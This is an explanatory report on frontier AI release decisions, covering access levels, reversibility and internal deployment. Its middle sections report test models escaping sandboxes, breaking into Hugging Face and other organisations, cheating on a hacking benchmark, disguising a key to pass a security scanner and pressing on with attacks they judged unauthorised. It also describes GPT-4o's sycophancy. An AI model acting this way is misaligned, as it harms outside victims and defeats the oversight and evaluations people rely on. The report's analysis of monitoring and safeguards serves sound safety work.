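# Release decisions for frontier AI models: what cannot be undone and what must be ready first

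## What is decided when an AI model is released?

Releasing an AI model means giving people outside the organisation that trained it some way to use, study or copy it. Releasing a small model takes little thought. A frontier model, meaning a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability reached at the time, takes more, because a model that can help a bank find flaws in its software could also help a thief find them.

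The labels "open" and "closed", which newspapers tend to use for releases, hide most of what the developer has chosen. In November 2026 the American company Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5.2 to all its users. A few days earlier Moonshot AI, a developer in Beijing, had released its model Kimi K3.1 Pro by putting the files online for anyone to download, as Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* reported. Anthropic can switch its model off for everyone, whereas Moonshot can switch off only its own service and has no way to reach the downloaded copies.

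### What a model consists of

The core of an AI model is a set of numbers called weights, which are stored in files. Training adjusts the weights little by little until the model gives useful answers, and they hold everything it has learned. They are expensive to produce, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the research, puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars.

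A model's weights need code to load them onto suitable chips and turn a request into an answer. The developer produced the weights using other code and a vast collection of training data. The developer usually builds a product around the model too, with an app, user accounts, filters on requests and answers, and perhaps a connection to a search engine. A developer can share any of these parts and keep the rest private. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts the parts by what an outsider could do with them: the model itself, material for analysing its risks (test results, records of the training data) and material for building it again (training code and settings).

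Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. People often call such models "open source", which usually overstates how open they are. Moonshot published the weights of an earlier model, Kimi K3, in July 2026 but withheld its complete training data and parts of the training process, according to Digital Trends' *China’s Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download*.

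A hosted model runs on servers that its developer controls, and people use it through an app or a programming interface. They receive the model's answers but not the weights that produce them. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what a host can do: monitor use, limit the rate of requests, detect unusual activity, cut off a user, update the safeguards, investigate abuse, and withdraw the model. If someone downloads the weights, the developer loses all of these powers over that copy. The new holder can also fine-tune the model (train it further) to add abilities or remove its refusals without the developer knowing.

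### Three decisions, one model

A developer releasing a model has to decide what to make available, who may run it, and what the running model can act on, such as the internet, code, files, accounts or money. *Position Paper* (Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson, 2024) divides model access in a similar way, into which parts a developer shares, how people may use each part, and which groups get it. It does not separately cover what the model can act on. This omission matters more now that developers sell models as agents that run commands and log in to other systems.

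Take an invented model, Tern, with one worrying talent: it finds flaws in software and writes working programs that exploit them.

Suppose the developer keeps Tern's weights on its own servers and gives access only to the security staff of twenty banks, after checking their identities. Each bank gives Tern a copy of its own code on a machine with no network connection. Tern finds flaws and the staff fix them. Even if Tern misbehaved badly, it could do little more than damage a copy of the code. The risk is low, even though Tern is as skilled here as in all the later scenarios.

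If the only change is that anyone with an email address can use Tern, people can paste in any code, including code that belongs to somebody else. The developer then needs filters to recognise attackers' requests, but these will let some attackers through and turn away some honest programmers. An attacker still has to carry Tern's program to the target by hand.

Tern's reach could also change while the twenty banks remain its only users. If it worked on the banks' live systems, with an administrator's password and an open internet connection, one wrong command could stop a payment system even though nobody involved meant any harm. Checking the users' identity would not prevent this.

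Finally, the developer publishes the weights. This merges the three decisions into one, because whoever downloads Tern decides who runs it and what to connect it to. A bank can keep using Tern as before without depending on the developer's goodwill or prices, but a criminal gang can also use the same model to attack the bank.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) states that a change in the setting where people use a model can alter its risk considerably, even if its capabilities stay the same. Concordia AI, a safety organisation, wrote the framework with Z.AI, a Chinese developer that publishes open-weight models, so this view is not limited to companies that keep their weights secret.

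Anthropic already sells one model under two names on this principle. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while organisations working in those fields can apply for Mythos. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) explains that when someone asks Fable to write an attack program, a filter blocks the request and an older, weaker model answers instead. The filter works because every request passes through Anthropic's computers, but anyone with the weights could run the model without it.

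Capability still matters. If Tern were no better than tools already free online, publishing it would add little danger, and the benefits to researchers and small companies would probably justify releasing it. For a model that could do real damage, *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions* (Kembery and Reed, 2024) suggests that developers draw up a grid, with forms of access, from a chat window to downloadable weights, along one side, and governments, trusted auditors, researchers and the public along the other. Each cell records a judgement of how good the evidence is that this form of access is safe for this group. To fill in the grid, a company must at least say which combinations it has tested.

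### Six levels of access

Solaiman studied how developers had released generative AI systems between 2018 and 2022 and arranged the options in six levels.

| Level | What outsiders get | What control the developer keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or a few chosen samples of output; they may not even know that the model exists | All of it |
| Gradual or staged | Successive versions, or wider access, over a set period | The choice to stop before the next step |
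| Hosted | An app or web page that takes a request and returns an answer | Filtering, monitoring, blocking users, changing or withdrawing the model |
| Cloud or programming interface (API) | A channel through which other software sends requests, sometimes with fine-tuning | The same powers, with a poorer view of the final user, who may be a customer's customer |
| Downloadable | The weights, without some other parts such as the training data | Licence terms and the unpublished parts; no view of how people use their copies |
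| Fully open | Weights, code, data and documentation | Practically none |

DeepMind kept its language model Gopher fully closed, the image generator Midjourney was available as a hosted service, OpenAI offered GPT-3 through an API, and the research collective EleutherAI made GPT-J fully open.

Solaiman calls the arrangement a gradient, and each step down the table does let outsiders examine more. The developer's control, however, drops most sharply between API access and downloadable weights. Until the weights can be downloaded, a developer that has made a mistake can still do something about it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds a level just before downloadable weights for interfaces that permit fine-tuning, such as the one for OpenAI's GPT-5. A customer can use such an interface to change how the model behaves, but the altered weights stay on the developer's servers and the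 developer can delete them.

Unlike the other release options, staged release is a timetable, and a developer can apply it to an app or a download. OpenAI published its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months in 2019. Stability AI tried something similar in 2022 with the image generator Stable Diffusion, offering a hosted version first, but the weights leaked after 12 days.

The levels also do not specify whether access is open to everyone or only to people the developer has approved. Approval works fairly well for a hosted model, because the developer can withdraw it. For a downloadable model, it depends on every recipient keeping the files private, so Solaiman judges it unreliable. The table does not cover reach. Most systems of those years produced text or a picture and took no further action.

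### Lending the tool and keeping the file

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) supplied the theory for releasing a model while keeping control of it. Structured access is a controlled interaction between a user and an AI system. The developer uses technical and often bureaucratic means to prevent harmful use and to stop users from escaping the restrictions by modifying or rebuilding the system.

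A file of model weights is information that people can inspect, copy and pass on. On the right computer, it is also a tool. A developer can therefore give others limited use of the model without giving them the weights.

Use controls govern who may use a model and for what. A developer that does not want its model used for medical diagnosis could remove medical texts from the training data, or leave the model unchanged and refuse customers who want diagnoses. Controls on modification and reproduction protect these use controls, which people could otherwise get around by retraining the model.

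Shevlane uses DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot, to show why developers cannot simply publish most of a model and hold back the dangerous part. Microsoft's researchers worried about offensive replies, so they published the model without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. Users could not chat with it unless they found substitute code online, and those who did could use the full model. Knowing how to run a model helps with both good and bad uses, so developers cannot limit that knowledge to the good ones.

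One objection to structured access is that it lets a developer with something to sell decide what everyone else may do with the model. Shevlane replies that governments or independent bodies could set the rules. He adds that publishing the weights lets users do as they like with the model but gives them no power over what others do with it, and in that sense is less democratic than it looks. He is right about this, but until somebody creates those bodies, customers of a hosted model have no such power either, and they have less freedom. His reply is therefore a much better defence of structured access under public rules than of the version companies practise today.

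It is also hard to stop others from reproducing a hosted model. A customer can train a new model on its answers, a technique known as distillation. White House officials accused Moonshot of doing this with an earlier version of Anthropic's Fable, and Digital Trends noted at the time that Moonshot had not publicly responded.

### Available to all, usable by some

A model can be available to everyone even though most people are unable to use it. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani et al., 2025) separates availability from accessibility and divides accessibility into three parts. Resourcing is the hardware and money that a model needs. Technical usability is how easily people can operate it, which depends on interfaces, tools and skill. Utility is what they can get out of it, which depends, for instance, on whether it works in their language.

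Their figures for early 2025 show how much resourcing can matter. Running even a compressed version of Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, required at least eight specialised chips costing about $200,000 in total. The chips needed for DeepSeek v3, a Chinese open-weight model, cost about $256,000. Neither sum includes the servers.

Kimi K3 is far bigger. Its download is about 1.56 terabytes, and Moonshot recommends running it on at least 64 such chips, according to 爱范儿's *Kimi K3开源最大的好处，不是给你下载来用* (2026). Sixty-four chips would cost about $2 million at $32,000 each, the price Solaiman and colleagues gave for the more expensive chip in their comparison. 爱范儿 also calculates that an enthusiast would need at least 25 well-equipped Mac mini computers just to hold the weights in memory, and adds that the machines would exchange data too slowly.

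Nobody outside the company that runs a free chat app can see or alter the model's weights, but someone with a phone can start using the app within a minute. The app belongs near the closed end of the six-level scale and Kimi K3 near the open end, yet the app may well affect thousands of times as many people. K3 itself was a hosted model before Moonshot published its weights. Krywko (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 and the rise of open-weight AI models*, reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after the hosted launch because demand exceeded its computing capacity.

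A model that is easy to use also attracts people with bad intentions, including those who could never have set one up themselves. Solaiman and colleagues cite the malicious code that people produced with early versions of ChatGPT and Google's chatbot Bard. A hosted model with a pleasant interface and weak filters can therefore do more everyday harm than a downloadable model so large that few people can run it.

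The price of hardware is not a safeguard, though. A cloud company can run a published model and sell access to it by the request, with whatever filters it likes or none. Moonshot's licence requires hosting businesses with more than $20 million in annual revenue to sign a separate agreement before commercial use, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 model weights under custom licence*, but a licence deters only those who fear a lawsuit. Smaller models can also be distilled from a large one and run on cheaper hardware. Most people who ran DeepSeek's R1 at home in 2025 were using such models, some of which fit on one Mac mini. And $2 million is a modest sum for a hostile government. Tse and colleagues expect the misuse of the largest open-weight models to come mainly from well-resourced actors.

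For Tern's developer, then, two things about a release decision matter more than how open it is: whether the developer can reverse it, and what must be ready before it takes effect. The developer can close an account or cut a network connection in minutes, but copies of published weights stay on other people's machines. It can also keep improving the filters around a hosted Tern for months after launch. If it publishes the weights, anything meant to protect people from Tern must be in the files, or in the defences of likely targets, by the day it publishes them.

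## When does a model first affect the outside world?

A model can affect the outside world months before its developer releases it. Before any bank could use Tern, the developer's staff would have trained it, tested its hacking skills and probably used it on their own software. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) predicted that the most advanced systems would be used first inside the companies that build them, and argued that this internal deployment is a key source of benefits and risks. In 2026, models being tested at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computers.

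### From the sandbox to the customer

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model has to pass a safety review before moving to the next stage.

During research, OpenAI's staff train and test the model in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers where it can run code without affecting other systems. The company now keeps frontier models off the live internet throughout training. At this stage, it relies mainly on isolation and on monitoring, in which other AI systems check the model's reasoning and actions and alert staff to anything suspicious. It cannot yet rely much on alignment, the model's tendency to do what people intend and stay within its limits, because training is still shaping that tendency.

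In internal deployment, employees use the model for practical work. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, it can reach the wider internet and the company's Slack messages, code and internal infrastructure. Strict isolation would prevent this work, since the model needs access to code to repair it. OpenAI therefore relies more on alignment, live monitoring and limits in the software around the model. OpenAI watches especially for attempts by the model to get round security restrictions or send sensitive information to unauthorised places.

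Once a model is deployed externally, customers partly decide what it can reach, for instance by running OpenAI's coding agent Codex on their own computers. Alignment and the controls around the model still matter most, but they must now also guard against strangers who may want to misuse it.

OpenAI decides for itself whether a model is ready. Its Safety Advisory Group may review the decision, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee it. The US state laws that mention internal use set no minimum standard for safeguards, as Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* points out.

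The idea of setting safety conditions for public release is older than the 2026 incidents. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* required the company to sufficiently reduce the risks of a model with "High" dangerous capabilities before deploying it. If a model reached the more serious "Critical" level, the company also had to reduce the risks during development, whether or not it planned a release. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the July break-in described below, as High, so the development requirement did not yet apply to it.

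### What each kind of reach adds

A safety review cannot approve "internal use" in general, because the term covers both a model that summarises documents and a model that administers servers. The review also has to decide what the model can access and do, and each added permission widens the range of harm the model could cause.

Even if Tern can only read the web, it can send information out, because fetching a page requires sending a request, and the request can carry information. If Tern can also run code, its mistakes can have direct effects. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model whose commands kept hanging. It tried to kill every process it had permission to kill on the machine it was using, but the command timed out before it did anything.

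Credentials, such as passwords and access keys, let a model act with somebody else's authority. A developer has to plan for the credentials a model might find as well as the ones it hands over. In the July break-in, agents used keys that people had left exposed on the public internet. With money, Tern could rent servers that its developer does not monitor or pay a stranger to do something it cannot do itself. Each ability can also make the others more useful. A model that can only read may find a password, but it cannot use the password without some way to log in.

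Switching off a model stops it from acting again but does not undo what it has already done. Engineers can easily repair some of the damage, for example by restoring a deleted file from a backup, rebuilding a server or cancelling a stolen password. Recovering a payment usually depends on the bank or the recipient. Once data has left an organization's systems, nobody can be sure of recovering every copy, and an organization that repairs its systems after an intrusion still cannot take back what the intruder read.

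A mild example occurred in the spring of 2026, when OpenAI asked one of its unreleased models to work on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model found a real improvement. OpenAI had told it to post the results only to Slack, but the contest's rules told entrants to post them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model's sandbox restricted it from doing so. Earlier models had given up at that point, but this one got past the restrictions after an hour of trying and posted the results on GitHub.

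OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other contestants had already seen it. Six later record-setting entries cited it, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The harm was slight, and the other contestants may have welcomed the post. If it had contained customers' private files, closing it just as quickly would not have kept them private.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into its systems while taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability in which a model must write working attacks on known software flaws.

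OpenAI (2026) identified the models as GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that it had never meant to release. To measure the most they could do, OpenAI had reduced their tendency to refuse dangerous requests and left off the filters that protect its public products. The models used flaws in the surrounding software to escape their isolated environment and reach the internet. They then looked for the answers to the test and inferred that Hugging Face might have them.

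OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes much of the incident to agents cheating on tasks that were too hard for them. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on an improvised message board. Most of the agents had already obtained the correct answer through an easier form of cheating. They carried on because they had read the test's published code and expected the grader to check how they had found the answer. OpenAI's version of the grader made no such check, so the break-in could not have improved their scores.

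Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. They noted in some of their recorded reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised, but went ahead.

IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face's investigators recovered records of about 17,600 actions the agents took from 9 to 13 July, including roughly two and a half days inside the company's systems. The agents ran code on dozens of servers and collected credentials. The only customer content they accessed was five datasets that seemed connected to ExploitGym or a related test. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced its credentials and found no sign that the agents had altered public models or datasets.

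Others suffered smaller intrusions. The agents took over an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company, and used it as a base. Modal's chief technology officer said the company's own platform was unharmed, according to Axios' *Second OpenAI agent incident tied to cybersecurity testing benchmark* (2026). The agents also used four accounts on four other services. At OpenAI itself, they gained full administrative control of a research cluster, though the company says its customers' data was unaffected.

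OpenAI had early warnings. In late May one of its teams saw agents leaving messages for each other on a message board and breaking the rules by accessing the internet. In early July the agents' activity knocked out a shared service, and the security staff who repaired it did not know about the message board or understand what it meant. OpenAI resumed the tests, and the agents were back on the internet by 8 July. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an AI agent had attacked it. OpenAI's security monitoring raised the decisive alert on 19 July, and a day later the company linked it to the attack on Hugging Face.

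The decision to resume testing therefore had more serious consequences than many product launches. The people who made that decision lacked information that colleagues had held for weeks.

Afterwards OpenAI locked away the prototype's weights, tightened its sandboxes and extended its monitoring to all frontier evaluations and all frontier reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns by trial and reward). When the company replayed the recorded activity through the new monitoring system, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the breach of Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. This is encouraging, but OpenAI's engineers knew by then what sort of behaviour to look for, and an alert helps only if somebody stops the model in time.

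### Other tests and other victims

The news from OpenAI prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. It found three incidents in which a model had broken into an outside organisation's working systems, each at a different organisation. That is about one incident per 47,000 runs, which is not reassuring because developers run so many tests.

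According to its prompts, Claude had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that helped with the tests, had left the systems connected, so Claude had not needed to escape from anything. CTV News reported that the models were Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model, and that the earliest cases dated from April. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, suspended all its hacking tests that day and notified the three organisations on 27 July.

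Mythos 5 kept treating its environment as simulated even after encountering evidence of a live connection. Anthropic diagnosed "motivated reasoning" and a willingness to do harm in order to finish a task, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. The company paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. The case shows why a developer has to test what a model can reach by trying the connections, since telling a model in its prompt that it has no internet access does not disconnect it.

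Meta disclosed in August that a model it was developing had also hacked an outside system after a testing company made a configuration mistake (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks*, 2026). The break-ins are therefore hard to blame on one careless company.

OpenAI's later review of its records turned up more cases, some of which had long gone unnoticed. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent looking for figures on public spending on medicines entered an Australian health services portal without permission and opened some private files. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that the company discovered this on 11 August and told the Australian government on 10 September. The authorities said the agent had not seen any individual's personal data. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100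 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to UA.News' *OpenAI resumes AI training without internet access*.

California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November over unsafe testing and called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". No court has tested that claim, and the incidents were not necessarily all successful attacks. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singled it out over a problem every major laboratory has identified (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*).

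### The pauses of August and September

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out a Critical level of hacking ability in Astra, its next major model. Astra had no part in the July break-in.

A model reaches that level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and write working attacks on them without human help. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a broad goal.

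Before it had settled whether Astra warranted a Critical rating, OpenAI stopped all internal work with the model that did not yet meet stricter security rules and extended monitoring to every use of it as an agent. The company confirmed the rating on 1 September, in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), after experts had watched the model find unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and build working attacks on both. If OpenAI had waited for that result, Astra would have spent more than three weeks of August in environments designed for weaker models.

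The wider slowdown was a response to both Astra and Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested this might be the first public case of a leading laboratory slowing down a model specifically because of its hacking ability.

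The new rules required monitoring, which OpenAI estimated used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. The rules also delayed many Astra jobs while engineers moved them to more secure machines.

There were signs that the models themselves had improved. OpenAI surrounded the hardest ExploitGym tasks with bait: security systems that a model could attack instead of doing its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in products, attacked them in 56% of trials, and Astra never did. The difference is large, but the test was modelled on an incident that OpenAI had just spent weeks studying.

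Less than three weeks later, on 20 September, another OpenAI model found a way onto the internet. The research model, which was still in training, was trying to identify the author of a blog post using what was supposed to be an offline copy of the web. When its searches failed, it found a gap in the network restrictions and used it to contact a public chatbot. It first got the chatbot to tell it the capital of France, then sent 18 more questions, 14 of which contained clues from its task.

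The harm was trivial, but the incident undermined OpenAI's safety case, a written argument, backed by evidence, that a model is safe enough for a stated use. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that the safety case depended on the model being unable to reach the live internet and on monitoring catching any attempt that succeeded. Monitoring caught this one in about 15 minutes, and a person began looking into it three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically, but it continued. Staff were confused about whether it should have stopped, and someone ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the reviewer acknowledged the alert. When OpenAI investigated further, it found other agents that had reached outside services by similar routes, and its monitoring had underrated the seriousness of some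 of those cases.

OpenAI stopped training, testing and tool-based use of its most capable models for 11 days. It abandoned further training of the model involved and resumed other work on 1 October without internet access. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that AI agents OpenAI had set to attack its own defences still found weaknesses in almost every service that had some outside connection. OpenAI patched the software and tightened the network again. On 23 October, the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research announced that they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system.

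The confusion over stopping the run has a more definite remedy. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, a central system that OpenAI introduced in November. Every research job that uses agents must have an approved safety case and needs Control Room's permission each time it asks a model for more output. Once somebody orders a stop, the output ends within 35 seconds. If Control Room breaks down, all the jobs lose permission. This system would have shortened the September incident considerably, but no method of stopping a run could have retrieved the questions already sent.

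### Is a gate at public release too late?

Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's test. Writing in Transformer, former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler compared the incident to a new aeroplane crashing on a test flight and hitting people who were not on board. OpenAI believes that the safeguards in its public products at the time would have prevented the break-in. If so, an inspector who checked only those products could have correctly approved them while a test elsewhere in the company caused the damage.

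Internal use carries other risks before launch. A dishonest employee could misuse a version of the model that has no refusals, or outsiders could steal the model's weights. A model could also damage the research on its successors by quietly altering experimental code. Such sabotage is harder to observe than a break-in, and the risk grows as developers hand over more of their work to models. Anthropic disclosed in June that Claude wrote over 80% of the company's internal code.

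Developers reply that they have to use models to find out how they behave. OpenAI has good evidence for this from the model that posted its contest results on GitHub. When a limited number of staff used it for long tasks, it behaved in ways that the existing tests had missed. It once disguised an access key to get it past a security scanner. Finishing those tests before anyone used the model would not have revealed this behaviour. OpenAI withdrew the model, built new tests based on these failures, trained it to remember instructions for longer and added a monitor that follows whole sessions. It then restored limited access, and several weeks later had seen no serious attempt by the model to get round the safeguards.

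This is a strong argument for limited internal use, but it does not show that the early users need a model with wide reach. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risks, warned in Fortune (2025) that gradual rollouts may expose the world to harmful behaviour before developers have fully dealt with it. The GitHub post was a small example of this, because other people got the results before OpenAI got its better tests.

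OpenAI also did not need a real victim to learn that its models could carry out an attack like the one on Hugging Face. Epoch AI, a research organisation, argues that several independent tests had already made such an attack foreseeable for frontier models without safeguards. The details would have been hard to predict, but a developer planning to test a model's hacking ability could reasonably have assumed that the model might be good at hacking.

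How much access a model needs depends on what its developer wants to learn. ExploitGym can measure hacking skill on machines with no route to the internet. To learn whether a model respects its limits during ordinary office work, staff eventually have to give it access to real files and accounts. They can start with copies of the files and with accounts that cannot make payments or delete anything, then add the rest after watching what the model does. A review before each increase in access would let OpenAI keep most of the learning it values. It would have helped Hugging Face much more than a review before launch, which is still needed and led OpenAI to hold back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

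Such reviews are only as good as the safety cases behind them. The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* quotes OpenAI calling safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledging how hard it is to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. In OpenAI's September run, in which the model happened to be looking for a blogger, the safety case's central assumption about the network was false. Adler told Nolan that the summer's pauses were a good first step, but that the industry needed predictable slowdowns that others could verify.

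## Which release decisions can be taken back?

A developer can nearly always take back its own part in a release by switching off a server, closing an account or deleting a download page. The effects on everyone else are harder to undo. People use "irreversible" for three different situations.

A release can be technically impossible to reverse. Once strangers have copied Tern's weights, the developer cannot recover every copy, even with payment or a court order. A release can also be too disruptive to reverse. Tern's developer could switch off the hosted version tomorrow, but if two hundred hospitals relied on it to check their software, the developer would probably hesitate for longer than it should. Harm can also outlast a successful withdrawal. If a thief uses Tern to empty a bank account, taking Tern offline the next day does not return the money.

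The table ranks eight decisions from easiest to hardest to reverse. The rollback time is based on a 2025 case in which OpenAI took about a day, and the other times are rough estimates.

| Decision | What the developer can undo | How fast | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing a filter | The change, for every user at once | Minutes to hours | Harmful answers that got through, or honest work that the filter blocked |
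| Revoking an account | That user's access | Minutes | Answers the user saved; the chance of a new account under another name |
| Removing a tool, such as internet access | Any further action through the tool | Seconds to hours | Messages sent, money spent, data copied or deleted |
| Rolling back an update | The model's new behaviour | About a day | Whatever people did on the model's advice in the meantime |
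| Retiring a hosted model | All use through the developer's service | Hours in an emergency, otherwise weeks or months | Disrupted work and attachments; models that others trained on its answers |
| Sharing weights with partners | Future deliveries, and copies that partners honestly delete | Days to weeks | Copies that a partner kept, lost or leaked |
| Publishing weights | The developer's own download page | Minutes | Every copy, including altered ones |
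| Publishing a method | The developer's own web page | Minutes | The knowledge itself |

A decision near the bottom of the table is not necessarily more dangerous than one near the top, since publishing the weights of a weak model is irreversible but may hurt nobody.

### Taking back a hosted model

In April 2025 OpenAI reversed an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because the update had made the model sycophantic, or too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

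OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, which quickly reduced much of the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the engineers wanted to avoid new faults. The first users had the flattering model for up to five days, and more than half of that time passed before OpenAI changed anything.

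Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI relied on the users' reaction and launched the model without testing specifically for sycophancy. User approval was a poor way to catch flattery, since people tend to like being flattered. OpenAI thinks that training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings probably helped cause the problem.

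OpenAI could restore the old behaviour for everyone because it still had the old version and every conversation passed through its servers. It could not undo what people had already done on the model's advice. The company later acknowledged that many people had come to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, and if any of them had quit a job that weekend because the model encouraged it, Tuesday's rollback did not reverse that decision.

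In August 2025 OpenAI had to reverse its removal of a model from ChatGPT. When it launched GPT-5 on 7 August, it removed GPT-4o and several other models so that users would not have to choose between them. VentureBeat's *ChatGPT users dismayed as OpenAI pulls popular models GPT-4o, o3 and more* reports that by the following afternoon Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised to restore GPT-4o for some users. Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism* reports Altman's admission that the company had "underestimated" how much people valued the model's qualities. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI restores GPT-4o access in ChatGPT after user complaints* (2025) confirmed that GPT-4o was back within a week. Restoring it was presumably easy because OpenAI had kept the model running for its API customers.

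People's dependence on the model had made it hard to remove. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) examined 1,482 posts from the campaign to keep GPT-4o. About 27% expressed an attachment to it, for instance as a companion. Other users had built their work around it, and one described it as a partner in a creative business. Everyone in this sample was writing about the campaign, so the percentage doesn't show how common such attachment was among ChatGPT's users in general.

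OpenAI prepared the next removal better. On 29 January 2026, it announced in *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* (OpenAI, 2026) that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February but stay available through the API. It explained that paying users had needed more time to move their work, that newer models now had some of the warmth they had missed, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Even so, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some people began building their own versions before the deadline. Without the weights, they could only imitate the model or keep paying to use it through the API.

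OECD's *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits After GPT-4o AI Companion Linked to Mental Health Harms* (2026) lists eight lawsuits alleging that GPT-4o's overly affirming answers contributed to suicides and mental health crises. The entry gives these concerns as a reason for the model's retirement, whereas OpenAI's announcement mentioned only usage and better replacements. If the allegations are true, retiring the model could protect other users but could not undo the harm already done.

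A developer can still withdraw a popular hosted model, as Anthropic did when the US government forced it to take Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 offline for some weeks in June 2026. Customers who fear such a withdrawal have a good reason to prefer open weights. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, lists as one benefit of open-weight models that they are a dependable base their provider cannot change or discontinue.

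### What customers carry away

Taking a hosted model offline does not remove its answers from customers' computers, and a customer with enough answers can build a partial substitute by distillation. The customer uses a program to send the model a very large number of questions covering the skills it wants. It saves the answers and, where possible, the reasoning that led to them, then trains its own model to produce similar answers. The original weights never leave their server. Closing the customer's account prevents it from collecting more answers, but the customer keeps the saved ones and the model trained on them.

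A distilled model is usually weaker than the original. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science and technology adviser, wrote in April 2026 that distillers could not replicate the full capabilities of American models but could strip out security protocols in the process, according to Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). If distillers then publish their model's weights, some of the hosted model's capabilities become permanently available, even though its developer never decided to publish anything.

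On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling US models. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies allege that since at least late 2024 the companies have extracted billions of tokens (the short pieces of text that models process) from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. To get past bans on users in China, the companies allegedly sent requests through cloud providers, resellers and a grey market of intermediaries called "transfer stations". They also allegedly bought premium subscriptions in bulk for teams of developers to share, and switched automatically to another route when a US company blocked one.

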